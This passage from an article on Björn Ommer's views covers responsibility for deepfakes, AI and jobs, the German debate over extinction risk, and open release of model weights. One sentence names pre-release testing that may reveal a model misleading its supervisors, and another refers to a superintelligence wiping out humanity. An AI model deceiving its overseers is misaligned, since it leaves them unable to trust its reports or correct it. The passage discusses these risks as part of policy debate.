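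This is the clearest rule about responsibility he has given, and it works well for scientists, who sign their papers, can look up every reference, and have a reputation to lose. None of this holds for an anonymous person who makes a deepfake at home, so the rule does not extend to the harm most closely connected with his own work.

Jobs are a further concern, though it is harder to say how worried Ommer is. In a June 2026 Deutschlandfunk article about young people's fear that AI will compete with them for work, he discussed how their view of AI is changing, according to MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Deutschlandfunk on AI and the Future of Work* (2026). He told LMU in 2025 that too many companies were "fixated on pure rationalization" when the greater benefit would come from doing new things. In 2023 he said that he did not want to make artists unemployed, which was a statement of intent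 rather than a forecast.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

There was a lively debate in Germany about existential risk from AI when Ommer spoke to n-tv. Six days before MCML's notice, Stoppel (2026) used a thought experiment in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* to show n-tv's readers how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The departure of an Anthropic employee had stirred up the debate, and some insiders considered extinction a real risk within a few years. That same month, the Stuttgarter Zeitung asked in *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) whether such scenarios distract from the real dangers.

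Critics of existential risk warnings argue that politicians have limited time and that a spectacular future disaster distracts them from duller harms that already have victims. They add that the warnings can benefit AI companies, which get to present their products as immensely powerful while lawmakers worry about the next decade. The argument has some merit, since a conference on superintelligence does not help a woman whose face is in a deepfake.

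But the danger could be real whatever motivated some signatories, and many had no AI product to advertise. Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who warns of uncontrollable AI, noted in his conversation with Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had signed a similar appeal in the autumn of 2023. Kahneman, he said, was not an AI expert but knew the weaknesses of the human mind that make new, far-reaching risks hard to judge. Those weaknesses are a problem for anyone who ranks risks by how tangible they are, because people find it easier to picture what has already happened, even if something else would be worse.

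The two kinds of danger also share some remedies. Thorough testing before release may reveal both that a model makes fake nude images of people on request and that it misleads its supervisors. A company that keeps the weights private can block abusive requests and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Ommer's emphasis on misuse is hard to reconcile with his case for open release, since nobody can recall a published model. In his interviews he has not named a capability level above which he would withhold the weights.

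Ommer puts human misuse first, which makes him sound like those who regard extinction risk as a distraction, but he is not known to have called it one or to have criticized the people who warn of it. Misuse can also be catastrophic, for example if someone used AI to develop a biological weapon.

Ommer also differs from many critics of the warnings in his view of the technology. He rejects the phrase "stochastic parrots" and thinks the public underestimates AI. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who responded to the pause letter in 2023 by pointing to the harms AI companies were already causing. Ommer shares their concern about present harms and the power of large companies.
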